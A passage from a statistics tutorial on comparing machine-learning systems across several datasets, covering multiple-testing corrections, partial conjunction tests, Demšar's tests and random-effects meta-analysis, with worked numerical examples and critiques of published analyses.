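*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* warned NLP researchers about this in 2017, but uncorrected counts remain common in machine learning. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 studies of a technique that creates artificial examples of rare classes. Nineteen of them rely on pairwise tests without correction, although they compare their proposal with a median of six competitors. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) analyzes 27,723 results from 885 papers at the 5% level, also without correction. When neither of two results has a standard deviation,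 it treats any difference between them as significant.

### Naming the datasets

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With five datasets, a gain counts as a win only if its p-value is at most 0.01. This keeps the probability of any false wins at or below 5%, but it misses many real gains.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer wins. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/N$, the next with $0.05/(N-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Every dataset before that point counts as a win. The guarantee holds even if the datasets are related.

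In the running example, dividing each gain by its paired standard error gives these one-sided p-values, which measure evidence that the treatment is better:

| Dataset | Gain / standard error | One-sided p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 7.91 | below 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| A | 2.12 | 0.0170 | 0.0125 |
| B | 2.12 | 0.0170 | 0.0167 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.0250 |
| D | −1.00 | 0.841 | 0.0500 |

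E, A and B are wins at the 5% level, but Holm's procedure stops at A and names only E.

The result depends on which tests the analyst counts as one family. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), a study of ways to adapt a language model to more languages, applies Holm's procedure to all 28 pairs of systems on each benchmark. Correcting only for a shortlist of the best systems would loosen the thresholds, but the size of the family would then depend on the results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits one statistical model to all the scores when comparing several models on a single benchmark.

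### Counting the datasets without naming them

A researcher who only wants to know how many datasets show a real gain can often support a larger number. To support a claim of at least $u$ datasets, the partial conjunction test has to rule out the possibility that only $u-1$ gains are real. Those real gains could produce arbitrarily small p-values, so the test discards the $u-1$ smallest and uses only the rest.

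*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* recommends two ways to combine the remaining p-values, both from earlier work by the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller. With $p_{(i)}$ as the $i$-th smallest p-value, they are

$$p^{u/N}_{\text{Bonferroni}} = (N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

$$p^{u/N}_{\text{Fisher}} = P\left(\chi^2_{2(N-u+1)} \ge -2\sum_{i=u}^{N} \ln p_{(i)}\right)$$

The analyst tests $u = 1$, then $u = 2$, and continues until a combined p-value exceeds 0.05. The last $u$ that passed is a lower bound on the number of datasets with a real gain, and it is too high at most 5% of the time. Bonferroni's version uses one p-value at each step and is valid under any dependence between datasets. It never counts more datasets than Holm's procedure identifies. Fisher's version uses all the remaining p-values, so several moderately small ones can add up to strong evidence, but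 it requires independent datasets.

The paper's comparison of two dependency parsers, Mate and Redshift, shows how much Fisher's method can add. A dependency parser works out which word each word in a sentence depends on. Mate got more of these links right in all seven genres of a corpus of English text, by 0.36 to 1.02 percentage points. From smallest to largest, the p-values are 0.0046, 0.0376, 0.0823, 0.0912, 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662, so the difference is significant at the 5% level in only two genres.

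To test whether Mate is better on at least five genres, the analyst drops the four smallest p-values. The product of the other three is $q = 0.0969 \times 0.0979 \times 0.1662 = 0.00158$, and $L = -\ln q = 6.45$. For three p-values, Fisher's formula reduces to

$$p = q\left(1 + L + \frac{L^2}{2}\right) = 0.00158 \times 28.27 \approx 0.045$$

which is just below 0.05. For six genres, only the two largest p-values remain, and the result is 0.083. Fisher's method therefore supports five genres. Bonferroni's supports one, because $7 \times 0.0046 = 0.032$ but $6 \times 0.0376 = 0.23$.

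Mate can be credited with a real advantage on at least five genres even though only two pass the test individually. If it had a real advantage on four genres at most, at least three would have no true gain. The product of three p-values from such genres would be above 0.069 about half the time, and as low as 0.00158 only 4.5% of the time. This argument doesn't establish which five genres have a gain, so naming the five with the smallest p-values would go beyond the guarantee. Holm's procedure supports naming only one, news magazines.

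The individual p-values may also be too large. The paper reports a "bootstrap size of 500", which probably means each resample contained 500 sentences, while the test sets had between 280 and 2,327. A resample smaller than the test set overstates the uncertainty, so the results for some of the larger genres might be significant if the resamples matched their test sets in size.

In the running example, Bonferroni's method supports one dataset, because $4 \times 0.0170 = 0.068$ for $u = 2$. Fisher's method supports two, with combined p-values of 0.009 for two datasets and 0.058 for three. The five gains give three wins by the usual count, two by Fisher's method, and one by either Bonferroni's method or Holm's procedure.

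### Checking the error rates by simulation

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* tests the counting methods 1,000 times on artificial p-values for 100 datasets with no true gain. For independent datasets, it reports that the probability of overcounting was 0.963 for the usual count, 0.001 for Bonferroni's and 0.021 for Fisher's.

These figures don't match the simulation as described. The usual count should be too high with probability 0.994, by the formula above. Bonferroni's should be too high with probability 0.049 and Fisher's with probability 0.05. The published figures look like the probability of counting at least two false wins, which is 0.963 for the usual count and 0.001 for Bonferroni's. The conclusion still holds because both corrected methods stay within 5%, but by a much smaller margin than in the paper.

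In a second simulation, 34 datasets were independent and the others formed two groups of 33 with correlated results. The usual count of wins was too high with probability 0.943, the Bonferroni count with probability 0.046 and the Fisher count with probability 0.234. These seem to be the probabilities of counting at least one false win. Fisher's method fails here because it treats correlated p-values as independent evidence, so an analyst who doubts that the datasets are independent should use Bonferroni's.

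### When a loss counts as a win

The paper then applies its methods to published results in four areas of NLP. In the last two comparisons, the datasets share test items, so only Bonferroni's count is valid.

| Comparison | Datasets | Significant at 5% | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing: Mate and SpaCy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Parsing: Mate and Redshift | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging: MIMICK and CHAR→TAG | 23 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
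| Sentiment: AE-SCL-SR and MSDA | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Word similarity: word2vec and GloVe | 12 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The table's tagging result is wrong. A tagger labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. MIMICK guesses a vector for an unfamiliar word from its spelling, while CHAR→TAG reads the spelling with a network trained as part of the tagger. According to the table, MIMICK is better than CHAR→TAG in at least 16 of 23 languages, but its accuracy is higher in only 13.

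The six languages that Holm's procedure names as wins for MIMICK include three in which it did worse:

| Language | MIMICK | CHAR→TAG | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 88.93 | 85.83 | 0.00000001 |
| Chinese | 85.69 | 81.84 | 0 |
| Czech | 90.81 | 90.17 | 0.00003 |
| Tamil | 81.55 | 84.97 | 0.0001 |
| Basque | 84.44 | 86.01 | 0.0000000004 |
| Indonesian | 89.34 | 89.81 | 0.0008 |

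These accuracies match the original results in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs* (2017), so this isn't a copying error. MIMICK scores lower in seven of the 11 languages where the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The likely cause is the kind of p-value. The hypothesis that MIMICK is better calls for one-sided p-values, which are close to 1 when MIMICK is clearly behind. A two-sided p-value is small whenever the two models clearly differ, whichever is ahead. The p-values came from a Wilcoxon test on accuracies per sentence, and the paper describes its null hypothesis as differences distributed symmetrically around zero, which suggests a two-sided test. (The table shows accuracy per word, which could in principle favor a different model, but hardly with a gap of 3.4 points in Tamil.)

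If the p-values are two-sided, the analyst can convert them to one-sided ones by halving $p$ where MIMICK is ahead and using $1 - p/2$ where it is behind. Bonferroni's count then falls from 6 to 3 and Fisher's from 16 to 4. Fisher's fourth language barely passes, with a combined p-value of 0.045.

The p-values may instead be one-sided, each in favor of whichever model was ahead. None of the 23 exceeds 0.5, which is odd for a two-sided test with so many small differences. If they are one-sided, the conversion is $p$ where MIMICK leads and $1-p$ where it trails, and both methods give 3.

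The same problem affects word similarity, where researchers compare a model's ratings of word pairs with human ratings. The paper marks YP-130 as a win for word2vec, although word2vec's correlation is 0.504 and GloVe's is 0.532. Correcting this lowers the Bonferroni count from 6 to 5. Some of the p-values in this comparison are also suspicious. On a rare-word dataset with 2,034 pairs, the paper reports a p-value of 0.24 for correlations of 0.482 and 0.414. Even an unpaired test would give about 0.01, unless the evaluation skipped most of the pairs. Yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.0001 for MC-30, which has only 30 pairs and a smaller gap between the correlations.

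In sentiment classification, two-sided p-values made Bonferroni's method too cautious. AE-SCL-SR, which adapts a classifier from one kind of product review to another, beats MSDA in 11 of 12 setups. In one of those 11, the lead is a single review out of 2,000 and the p-value is 0.95. A one-sided test would give about 0.5, so the p-values are evidently two-sided. When they are converted to one-sided values, Bonferroni's method supports 10 setups instead of 6, the same number as the usual count. The paper had used this comparison to show that the usual count can be much too optimistic.

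Researchers should therefore use one-sided p-values in a direction they chose before seeing the results, and check the sign of every gain they count. If they have no direction in mind, they can test both and double the smaller combined p-value. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional replicability*, proved that Bonferroni's method doesn't need the doubling when $u$ is greater than $(N+1)/2$. With 23 languages, that covers claims about 13 or more. For claims about fewer languages, doubling can be necessary because one model may be better on some datasets and worse on others.

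That is what happened with MIMICK. *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (2019) proposes a lower bound on the number of studies with an effect in each direction, each using half of the 5% error rate. Applying Bonferroni's method to the converted p-values gives lower bounds of three languages where MIMICK is better and three where CHAR→TAG is better. The evidence is inconsistent under that paper's definition, so the useful next step is to find out how Hungarian, Chinese and Czech differ from Tamil, Basque and Indonesian. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) suggests also bounding the number of studies with no benefit, since a treatment that helps in some places may do nothing or cause harm in others.

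### Why a count of significant wins is a poor summary

Tests on small datasets can miss real gains, and correcting for false wins doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the treatment in the running example had a true gain of exactly 0.020 on all five datasets. The probability of a significant one-sided result would be 0.94 on E, with 1,000 queries, but 0.17 on A, with 50. On average, 2.4 of the five results would be significant. A reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the treatment works on some kinds of data and fails on others.

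Meta-analysts call this vote counting. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter in the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviews of medical evidence, calls vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable". The textbook chapter *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example of three studies in which only the first has a significant result. All three estimate an effect of about −0.3 to −0.4 standard deviations, and the third estimate is larger than the first. Adding the second and third studies should make a reader more confident, but counting significant results makes the evidence look weaker.

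Demšar made the same argument about machine learning. If one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 datasets but never significantly, any single win could be luck, but it is not credible that all of them were. Counting only significant wins discards this evidence.

The partial conjunction test avoids some of this loss, as Fisher's method did for Mate. But its result is still a lower bound that depends on the sizes of the test sets, so a count of two out of five doesn't mean the treatment fails on the other three.

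### Treating each dataset as one observation

Demšar's recommended tests do not use the significance of individual results. They use one number from each dataset, the gain, and measure uncertainty by how much the gains vary between datasets. Because the tests don't require scores for individual items, a reader can apply them to an ordinary table of results.

The sign test uses only the direction of each gain. If neither model tends to be better, each should win about half the datasets, as in a series of coin tosses. In the running example, the treatment wins on four of five datasets. The probability of four or more wins by chance is 6/32, so the two-sided p-value is 0.375. SPLADE beats BM25 on 15 of 18 datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

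The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the order of the gains. The analyst ranks them by size, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative gains separately:

| Dataset | Gain | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.010 | 1 |
| D | −0.020 | 2 |
| B | 0.030 | 3 |
| E | 0.050 | 4 |
| A | 0.060 | 5 |

The positive ranks sum to 13 and the negative ranks to 2. Under the null hypothesis, the gains are distributed symmetrically around zero, so each rank is equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative gain, and all 32 patterns of signs are equally likely. In three of them, the negative ranks sum to 2 or less: no gain is negative, only rank 1 is negative, or only rank 2 is negative. The two-sided p-value is $2 \times 3/32 \approx 0.19$.

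Five datasets are too few for this test. Even if the treatment won on all of them, the two-sided p-value would be $2/32 = 0.0625$. With six datasets, the smallest possible value is 0.031.

Demšar's table of critical values for the sign test lists five wins out of five as significant at the two-sided 5% level, but its 5% row is correct only for a one-sided test. The mistake affects the article's main example, which compares two versions of a decision-tree learner on 14 datasets. One version wins on 11, counting one of the two ties as a win, and Demšar calls this significant, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. The Wilcoxon test finds a significant difference in the same data, with rank sums of 93 and 12 and a p-value of about 0.01, because the losses were mostly small.

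Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon test to a paired t-test. The t-test assumes that the gains follow a bell curve and that a point means the same on every dataset, and one extreme gain can distort its result. The Wilcoxon test reduces that distortion by ranking the gains, but it still assumes that a larger gain on one dataset matters more than a smaller gain on another. The sign test doesn't assume this, but it detects fewer real differences. For more than two models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all the models on each dataset and compares their average ranks. With some of the usual follow-up tests, the result for two models can depend on which other models were in the comparison.

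These tests remain in common use, and the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests are the two most frequent in the studies that *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reviews. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon and sign tests to compare two versions of a multilingual system, treating each language as one observation. Because it repeats the tests on ten datasets, it also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among the declared wins. This correction gives a weaker guarantee than Holm's but finds more real differences when there are many tests. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new version is significantly better on nine of the ten datasets by the Wilcoxon test and on eight by the sign test.

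Demšar's tests assess whether gains tend to be positive across datasets in general. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* wrongly describes them as testing whether at least one dataset shows a difference. In the running example, the gain on E is almost eight standard errors above zero, which is overwhelming evidence of a real gain on that dataset, while the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.19. Both results are correct, because the treatment is better on E but five datasets are too few to show that it would usually be better on others like them.

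Demšar's tests assume that the datasets are independent and that the gain on each has been measured reliably. The second assumption is doubtful in the running example, where dataset A has the least certain gain but gets the highest rank in the Wilcoxon test.

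## Combining the gains into one estimate

In the running example, dataset A has the largest but least reliable gain. Meta-analysis therefore averages the gains, giving more weight to those with smaller variances. The analyst has to decide whether the datasets share one true gain or each has its own, because the decision changes the weights and the interval.

### Weighting by precision

The gains on datasets A and B have variances of 0.0008 and 0.0002. If both estimate the same true gain, any weighted average of the two is correct on average, so the best weights are those that make its variance smallest. Equal weights give a variance of $(0.0008 + 0.0002)/4 = 0.00025$, which is higher than the variance from using B alone. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give $0.2^2(0.0008) + 0.8^2(0.0002) = 0.00016$, which is lower than the variance from either dataset alone.

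In general, if the datasets are independent, an average with weights $a_i$ has the variance $\sum a_i^2 V_i$. Moving a little weight from one dataset to another lowers this sum whenever $a_iV_i$ is larger for the first than for the second. At the minimum, $a_iV_i$ is therefore the same for every dataset, which makes each weight proportional to $1/V_i$. The summary effect $M$ and its standard error are

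$$M = \frac{\sum W_i Y_i}{\sum W_i}, \qquad SE(M) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum W_i}}, \qquad W_i = \frac{1}{V_i}$$

where $Y_i$ is the effect size on dataset $i$, here the raw gain, and $V_i$ is its paired variance.

### One true gain for every dataset

The fixed-effect model assumes that the true gain is the same on every dataset and that the observed gains differ only because each test set is a limited sample of items. For the running example, the calculation is:

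| Dataset | Gain | Variance | Weight (1/variance) | Share of weight | Weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.00080 | 1,250 | 3% | 75 |
| B | 0.030 | 0.00020 | 5,000 | 11% | 150 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.00010 | 10,000 | 23% | 100 |
| D | −0.020 | 0.00040 | 2,500 | 6% | −50 |
| E | 0.050 | 0.00004 | 25,000 | 57% | 1,250 |
| Total | | | 43,750 | 100% | 1,525 |

The summary effect is $1525/43750 = 0.035$, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{43750} = 0.0048$ and a 95% interval from 0.025 to 0.044. The item differences have the same standard deviation in all five datasets, so the weights are proportional to the number of queries and the estimate equals the micro-average. With real data, a dataset whose item differences are noisier than the others' gets less weight than its share of the queries.

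Dataset E holds 57% of the weight. If it had 100,000 queries instead of 1,000, it would hold 99%, and the other four datasets would hardly affect the estimate. That is reasonable if the true gain is the same on every dataset, since E would then be the best measurement of it. But a model that helps with duplicate questions may not help with scientific claims. In the Cochrane Handbook chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) report that statisticians generally consider identical effects implausible even among medical trials, unless the treatment has no effect.

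### Measuring how much the gains disagree

Cochran's $Q$ measures whether the gains differ by more than sampling of items would produce. It adds up the squared distances from the summary effect, each multiplied by its weight:

$$Q = \sum W_i (Y_i - M)^2 = 0.79 + 0.12 + 6.18 + 7.52 + 5.73 = 20.3$$

If all $k$ datasets shared one true gain, $Q$ would follow a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, so it would average 4 here. A value of 20.3 or more would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. C, D and E contribute nearly all of $Q$. A's gain is further from the average than E's, but A contributes little because its gain is so uncertain.

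$I^2$ expresses the excess as a share of the total:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q} = \frac{16.3}{20.3} = 80\%$$

About 80% of the variation in the observed gains therefore comes from differences in the true gains, and the rest from the limited number of queries. The Handbook's rough guide describes 75% or more as considerable heterogeneity, though Deeks and colleagues warn against using such thresholds mechanically.

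$I^2$ depends on the size of the test sets as well as on how far apart the true gains are, so it is not a measure of that spread. If the five gains stayed the same but every dataset had ten times as many queries, $I^2$ would rise to 98%. With a tenth of the queries, $Q$ would be 2.0 and $I^2$ would be 0%, since analysts set negative values to zero. A low $I^2$ on small test sets may only mean that the data are too noisy to reveal differences between the true gains.

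The between-dataset variance $T^2$ does estimate the spread of the true gains. The method of DerSimonian and Laird, from 1986, finds it by setting $Q$ equal to the value expected for a given spread:

$$T^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{\sum W_i - \sum W_i^2 / \sum W_i} = \frac{16.34}{26429} = 0.00062$$

Its square root, $T = 0.025$, is in points of nDCG@10, so it is easier to interpret. The true gains typically differ from their average by about 0.025, which is as large as the average.

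An equivalent formula for $Q$ is $\sum W_iY_i^2 - (\sum W_iY_i)^2/\sum W_i$. Sertkan and colleagues misprint it, with $Y_i$ squared in the second sum as well. In the running example, code that used the misprinted formula would make $T^2$ more than four times too large.

### Letting the true gain vary

The random-effects model assumes that each dataset has its own true gain and that these true gains follow a distribution, usually a normal one, with variance $T^2$. An observed gain then differs from the average for two reasons, so its variance is $V_i + T^2$ and its weight is one over that sum:

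| Dataset | Variance + T² | New weight | Share of weight | Share in the fixed-effect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00142 | 705 | 12% | 3% |
| B | 0.00082 | 1,222 | 21% | 11% |
| C | 0.00072 | 1,392 | 24% | 23% |
| D | 0.00102 | 982 | 17% | 6% |
| E | 0.00066 | 1,519 | 26% | 57% |

The weighted gains add up to 149.2 and the weights to 5,820, so the summary effect is 0.026 with a standard error of 0.0131. The 95% interval runs from −0.0001 to 0.051, so it just includes zero, which the fixed-effect interval easily excluded.

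The weights become more equal because $T^2$ is the same for every dataset. More queries make E's gain more precise, but they add no information about how gains vary across datasets. Even with 100,000 queries, E would get only 27% of the weight if $T^2$ stayed the same. When $T^2$ is large compared with the sampling variances, the weights are nearly equal and the estimate is close to the macro-average. Here the macro-average is 0.0260 and the random-effects estimate is 0.0256.

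More even weights can be a drawback when small datasets differ systematically from large ones. Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, describe trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack. Several small trials found a benefit, while two large ones, with 58,050 and 6,213 patients, found none. A random-effects analysis gives more weight to the small trials, which medical researchers usually suspect of bias. In retrieval, small datasets may instead be more trustworthy, because some of the smallest collections, such as TREC-COVID, have the most thorough judgments.

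$T^2$ also includes any bias that varies between datasets. If unjudged documents lower a dense retriever's measured gain a lot on one collection and hardly at all on another, that difference adds to $T^2$ as if the true gains differed.

Some analysts use the fixed-effect model unless the $Q$ test is significant. Deeks and colleagues say analysts should never choose a model this way. The test often misses real heterogeneity when datasets are small or few. Analysts should instead choose based on what they believe about the datasets and want to learn from them.

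### Why the usual interval is too narrow

The interval from −0.0001 to 0.051 uses the normal multiplier of 1.96, which doesn't account for the uncertainty in $T^2$, estimated here from only five gains. The Q-profile method is one way to measure that uncertainty. It keeps every value of $T^2$ that would make the observed disagreement unsurprising. In the running example, the corresponding values of $T$ range from 0.010 to 0.090, so the true gains could be fairly similar or very different.

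A better estimate of $T^2$ doesn't solve the problem. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) chooses the $T^2$ that best fits the gains, allowing for the average being estimated from the same data. Deeks and colleagues cite a large simulation study that recommended it, and it is now the default in RevMan, Cochrane's software. In the running example, REML gives a $T^2$ of 0.00060 instead of 0.00062. The estimated average gain is still 0.026, but the normal interval becomes 0.0003 to 0.051, which excludes zero. Because a change in the fifth decimal place of $T^2$ is enough to make the result significant, neither interval is a good basis for a yes-or-no conclusion.

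The Hartung–Knapp method, which Sidik and Jonkman proposed independently, changes the interval and leaves the estimate alone. It first checks how widely the gains are scattered around the average compared with what the weights $W_i^*$ of the random-effects model imply:

$$q = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum W_i^*(Y_i - M)^2 = \frac{4.14}{4} = 1.04$$

It then multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{q}$ and replaces 1.96 with the multiplier from a t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for five datasets. The interval becomes $0.026 \pm 2.78 \times 0.0133$, or −0.011 to 0.063. REML gives the same interval to three decimals.

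van Aert and Jackson (2019), in *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, show that this is equivalent to an ordinary weighted regression with only an intercept. The conventional method assumes that the variances are exactly right. The regression needs them to be right only in proportion to one another, because it estimates their overall scale from the data.

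IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, tested both methods by simulation. They generated 10,000 meta-analyses for each combination of settings, with a true average effect of zero, so a correct test at the 5% level would find a significant effect 5% of the time. These are the results for five studies of a continuous outcome, with $I^2$ between 25% and 90%:

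| Study sizes | False alarms, DerSimonian–Laird | False alarms, Hartung–Knapp |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.7–12.7% | 4.7–5.5% |
| One study a tenth the size of the others | 8.2–13.6% | 5.5–6.7% |
| Half large, half small | 9.9–14.7% | 5.6–7.9% |
| One study ten times the size of the others | 11.6–14.5% | 5.3–9.9% |

The last row is closest to the running example and to suites, such as BEIR, in which one or two datasets contain a large share of the queries. Hartung–Knapp is much better in this case but can still produce twice as many false alarms as it should. IntHout and colleagues advise extra caution with five or fewer studies of very unequal size.

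They also reanalyzed 689 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews. Of the 315 that were significant with DerSimonian–Laird, 79 (25%) were not significant with Hartung–Knapp, while only 14 changed in the other direction. Among meta-analyses with at most five studies, where the largest study was more than five times the size of the smallest, 27 of 50 significant results lost significance. Nobody knows which of these results were false, but the choice of interval clearly matters when there are few studies and they differ greatly in size.

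Hartung–Knapp also has faults. With two studies, the t multiplier is 12.7 and the interval is often too wide to be useful. When the gains are close together, $q$ is below 1 and the correction reduces the standard error. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examined a more conservative version that sets $q$ to 1 in such cases. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, considered the method a suitable replacement for the standard one, but recommended reporting the standard results too, to show how much the results depend on the choice of method.

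Recent advice mostly favors Hartung–Knapp. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, strongly recommends it as the primary method. RevMan still defaults to the normal interval but prompts users to switch when $T^2$ is above zero and there are more than two results. The Ranger toolkit of Sertkan and colleagues uses DerSimonian–Laird with a normal interval, so researchers who use it on a handful of datasets should recalculate the interval with Hartung–Knapp, which requires only the gains and the random-effects weights.

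### Better on average or better on the next dataset

The interval for the average doesn't describe how much the gains vary. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, illustrated this by comparing eight real trials that had no detectable heterogeneity with 80 invented studies whose effects varied widely in size and direction. Both sets had exactly the same average and standard error, because the larger number of invented studies compensated for their greater spread.

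A prediction interval gives the range in which the true gain on a new, similar dataset is likely to fall. It combines the spread of the true gains with the uncertainty of their average:

$$M \pm t\sqrt{T^2 + SE(M)^2}$$

Higgins and colleagues proposed a t multiplier with $k-2$ degrees of freedom. With five datasets the multiplier is 3.18, and the interval is $0.026 \pm 3.18 \times 0.0281$, or −0.064 to 0.115. The treatment might therefore raise nDCG@10 by 0.1 on the next dataset or lower it by 0.06. If the estimates of the average and the spread were exact, the true gain on a new dataset would be positive 85% of the time. Allowing for their uncertainty with the same t-distribution lowers that figure to about 79%.

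A model can beat the baseline on average and still do worse on many datasets. In Higgins and colleagues' example of 14 psychological studies, the average effect was 0.36 standard deviations with an interval from 0.19 to 0.53, but the prediction interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74. Adding datasets makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the true spread. With hundreds of datasets, an average gain of 0.026 and a true spread of $T = 0.025$, the average gain would be clearly positive, but the model would still be worse on about one dataset in seven.

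With few datasets, the prediction interval is unreliable, and analysts disagree about which multiplier to use. The current Cochrane Handbook uses a $t$ multiplier with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which gives −0.052 to 0.104 in the running example. The R package metafor defaults to a normal multiplier, which gives −0.029 to 0.081. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that $k-2$ degrees of freedom, another option, has no convincing theoretical basis either.

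Mátrai and colleagues also calculated what share of the true effects each simulated interval contained. With seven studies and an $I^2$ of 71%, most methods' 95% intervals contained only 80–90% of the true effects on average. The parametric bootstrap, which uses repeated simulation, came close to 95% on average, but few individual intervals did. With five studies, about 60% of its intervals contained more than 99% of the true effects, and a few contained only 20–60%. A single published interval may therefore be far too wide or far too narrow, and readers can't tell which. For the running example, the safe conclusion is that five datasets are too few to rule out a loss on the next one.

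### Reading a forest plot

A forest plot shows each gain, its interval and the summary effect on a common scale. Here is a simple one for the running example, with the Hartung–Knapp interval for the average and the prediction interval with $k-2$ degrees of freedom as a dotted line:

```
A                                 |--------------o--------------
B                                 |-------o------
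C                              ---|--o----
D                  ----------o----|-----
E                                 |         ---o---
Average                        ---|-----X---------
Next dataset      ................|.............................
                      -0.04       0       0.04      0.08      0.12
```

The vertical line marks a gain of zero, and a dataset whose interval crosses it has no significant gain on its own. In a published plot, the area of each marker usually shows the dataset's weight, which helps offset the attention drawn by long, uncertain intervals such as A's. The combined estimate is traditionally drawn as a diamond as wide as its interval.

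It is best to look at the datasets before the summary. If their intervals mostly overlap, the average describes them well. Here E's interval lies entirely to the right of C's and D's, so the average of 0.026 falls in a gap between two different results. The plot may also show that all the small datasets are on one side, or that one dataset is far from the rest.

### Weights that change a ranking

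A study of multilingual AI agents shows how much weights can matter in practice. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested whether a model takes the same steps, such as searching or translating, when it gets the same task in another language. Their measure, retention, is the agreement between two languages divided by the agreement between two runs in the same language. It isn't a gain over a baseline, but averaging it over six benchmarks raises the same question about weights. These are the results for four models without random sampling of outputs:

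| Model | All pairs of runs pooled | Each benchmark weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.733 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.728 | 0.746 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.709 | 0.713 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.708 | 0.715 |

The paper states that the models rank in the same order either way, but in its own figures Qwen3 comes first in one column and Gemma in the other, and the last two models also change places. The main finding, that the four models have similar retention, holds in both columns.

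Pooling weights each benchmark by its number of pairs. FLORES-200, a translation benchmark that the study ran in 21 languages, contributes 63,000 cross-language pairs per model, while XCOPA, a reasoning benchmark in 11 languages, contributes 5,500. FLORES-200 has over a third of the weight, compared with a sixth under equal weighting. This helps Qwen3, which retains more than Gemma on FLORES-200 (0.756 against 0.738) but far less on XQuAD (0.614 against 0.772).

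But this alone doesn't put Qwen3 first. The number of cross-language pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of languages, while the number of same-language pairs grows linearly. FLORES-200 therefore has about 35% of the weight in the ratio's numerator and 28% in its denominator. Recalculating from the paper's results with the cross-language weights in both gives 0.740 for Gemma and 0.731 for Qwen3, so the change in first place comes from using two sets of weights in one ratio. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the effect size within each dataset before averaging, as meta-analysis does.

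The number of pairs is also a poor measure of precision, because pairs from the same task are not independent. For Gemma, the interval for the difference between same-language and cross-language agreement is narrower on XNLI than on FLORES-200, although XNLI has half as many pairs.

### Explaining why the gains differ

When gains vary this much, the most useful question is often why. A moderator is a property of a dataset that might explain the differences, such as its domain, the length of its queries or the type of its judgments. Meta-regression estimates how the gain changes with the moderator $x$:

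$$Y_i = b_0 + b_1x_i + u_i + e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the sampling error, with variance $V_i$, and $u_i$ is the difference in true gains that the moderator doesn't explain. If $x$ is 1 for scientific collections and 0 for others, $b_1$ is the difference between the two groups' average gains. Comparing the groups' p-values instead would be a mistake, because small test sets alone can keep a group's gain from being significant.

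Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies. In the running example, the five datasets can be divided into two groups in 15 ways. If the analyst leaves out $u_i$, as a fixed-effect regression does, ten of these divisions produce a significant difference at the 5% level. The division that explains the most variation separates C and D from A, B and E, and it accounts for 82% of $Q$. Any property that only C and D share, even an irrelevant one, would therefore look like a convincing explanation. Including $u_i$ reduces the number of false findings, but five datasets are still too few.

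Larger suites have a related problem, because dataset properties tend to be correlated. If the scientific collections also have longer queries and fewer judgments, a regression can't reliably separate the effects of the three. Analysts should therefore choose one or two moderators before they see the gains. They can still explore others afterwards, as long as they present the results as hypotheses to test on new datasets.

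A pattern across datasets may also fail to hold within them. Gains might be larger on collections whose queries are longer on average, even though the longer queries within each collection gain less. Reviewers of medical trials often have only each study's averages, so they can't check for this. A team that ran both models has the scores for each query, so it can test whether longer queries gain more within each dataset, using hundreds of queries instead of five averages.

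A simpler check is to repeat the analysis with each dataset left out in turn. These are the random-effects estimates with the DerSimonian–Laird method and normal intervals:

| Dataset left out | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.026 | −0.0001 to 0.051 |
| A | 0.021 | −0.008 to 0.049 |
| B | 0.024 | −0.009 to 0.057 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.0004 to 0.061 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.011 to 0.058 |
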